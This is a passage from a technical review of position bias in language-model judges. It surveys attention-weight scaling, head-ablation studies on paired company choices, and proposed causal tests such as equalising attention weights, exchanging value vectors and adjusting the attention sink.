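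| Model | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 98.6 | 67.0 | 62.4 | 83.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 7B, scaled | 97.6 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 98.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vicuna 7B, scaled | 95.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 74.2 | 39.0 | 70.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, scaled | 41.2 | 17.0 | 49.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 |

In Vicuna, a factor above 1 moved attention towards the beginning of the list, and a negative factor moved it towards the end. This is some of the best evidence that attention weights can cause a position effect, because changing the scores behind the weights shifted the effect. In a separate test, doubling the attention weight on the 25th pair in the list made the model better at retrieving that pair.

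This evidence is limited because Yu and colleagues chose each channel partly by how much retrieval improved on a small set of examples when they scaled it, and the channel may encode more than position. In LLaMA-2 13B, scaling mostly reduced performance. The evidence is also limited because the task, like the document tests of Hsieh and colleagues, was to find an answer rather than to choose between two.

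Changing the positional encoding is another way to shift the attention weights. *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) rescales RoPE's position numbers by a different factor in each layer. A smooth curve sets the factors, so the search for good factors has to adjust only a few numbers. If such a change reduces a bias, the positional encoding contributed to that bias, but it takes another test to tell whether the encoding acted through the attention weights on the answers or through the states that earlier layers built.

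### Which heads favour a position?

Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, studied a choice much closer to the judge's. They asked Qwen2.5 models which of two companies was the better investment by criteria such as growth, risk or dividends. They tested every pair of 18 large technology and media companies in both orders, with two wordings and four styles of adviser, for a total of 73,440 observations per model. They measured bias as the probability of choosing a company when it comes first minus the probability when it comes second.

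With the neutral adviser and one of the wordings, the typical bias ranged across criteria from 62 to 83 percentage points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23 to 83 points in the 7-billion model. In the 14-billion model it was close to zero for most criteria, but 28 points for risk. When the prompt described a conservative adviser, the 14-billion model favoured the second company by 49 points on growth.

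To find the heads responsible, Dimino and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how the score difference between the two companies changed. The heads with the largest effects were mostly in the middle and later layers. Dimino and colleagues call the heads that recurred across criteria and wordings universal bias heads. They found five in each of the two smaller models and 13 in the largest.

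A large effect on the score difference does not necessarily mean that a head favours a position. Suppose that the first company's lead is 3 when X comes first and 1 when Y does. The average, 2, is the effect of position, and the remaining 1 is a preference for X. These are the results of removing two invented heads:

| | Lead with X first | Lead with Y first | Position effect | Preference for X |
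|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head removed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Position head removed | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Company head removed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With X first, removing either head lowers the lead by 1. Comparing both orders is the only way to tell which head contributes to the position bias. Averaging the signed changes over both orders would cancel the preference for a company, but averaging their absolute values would not.

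Removing a head removes both its attention weights and the content it passes on, so the experiment cannot show whether the head attends too much to one company or passes on different information about the two companies. Setting the head's output to zero may also give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Dimino and colleagues leave activation patching to future work. Their results are most useful as a list of heads to examine with a more specific test.

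### A test for the judge with two answers

The first step is to measure the position effect well. Each pair should appear in both orders, with the labels varied separately, and the set should include both close calls and clear ones. The verdict should come from the text the judge writes. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge did not begin its response with a verdict. The flip rate was 89.7% for verdicts read from first-token probabilities, compared with 47.5% for the written verdicts.

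The test should cover judges with different preferences, including some that favour the second answer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the first of two equally good answers would win about 45% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24% with GPT-4o-mini and 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The internal tests require open models. Li and colleagues found that position bias is generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, so a cause found in a small judge may matter less in a large one.

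The next step is to equalise the attention weights on the two answers while the judge produces its verdict. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides a model for this. It keeps a head's total weight on two mentions of a name, divides it equally between them and leaves the rest of the weights and the value vectors unchanged. In the invented judges below, one head gives 0.2 of its weight to the opening tokens, which contribute nothing, and 0.8 to two equally good answers. The first answer's lead is its weight times its support, minus the same product for the second:

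| Source of the bias | Weights on first and second | Support for first and second | Lead of the first | Lead with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Content | 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Content, despite the weights | 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

All three judges prefer the first answer equally strongly, but equalising the attention weights removes the bias only when the weights cause it. The last judge prefers the first answer even though it attends more to the second. Phi-4-mini similarly attended to late options but chose early ones.

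One can check the result by exchanging attention weights or value vectors between the two orders. In one test, answers X and Y would keep their value vectors from the run with X first but receive their weights from the run with Y first. In the other, they would keep their weights and receive the other run's value vectors. This is practical with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys but not values. If an exchange moves the verdict towards that of the other run, the exchanged component carries the order effect at that point.

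Testing the sink requires a different change. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes a proposal by Qiang and colleagues to scale the attention weight on the initial token. For the judge, the freed weight should go to all other tokens in proportion to what they already receive, so that the ratio between the two answers stays the same. In the table, removing the 0.2 on the opening tokens would raise every lead from 0.20 to 0.25. A sink in a single head can therefore change the strength of a preference but not its direction. In a whole model, it might also change the direction if it suppresses some heads more than others.

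Finally, one can let the first answer attend to the second, as in PINE, or give both answers the same position numbers. The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The heat map is darker over the preferred answer | Little, because the weights may only accompany the choice |
| Equalising the weights on the answers removes the bias | The weights on the answers cause the bias |
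| Lowering only the weight on the opening tokens removes the bias | The sink contributes to the bias |
| Exchanging the value vectors reverses the verdict, and exchanging the weights does not | The content of the answers' states carries the bias |
| The bias disappears when each answer can attend to the other | The causal mask contributes to the bias |
| The bias disappears when only the position numbers change | The positional encoding contributes, perhaps through the weights |

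A positive result for attention weights would need a control like the one Gupta and colleagues used, in which equally large changes in other layers have little effect. The judge should also remain accurate on clear pairs, since an intervention that damages it could make its verdicts random and so appear to remove the bias. A negative result counts only if the intervention changed the weights substantially. The experiment that raised attention to function words was weak in this respect.

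If content carries the bias, attention in earlier layers may still have produced it. The states of the second answer contain information that its tokens took from the first answer, in proportions set by the attention weights of those layers. Checking this would require repeating the test on those weights, layer by layer, while the judge reads the second answer.
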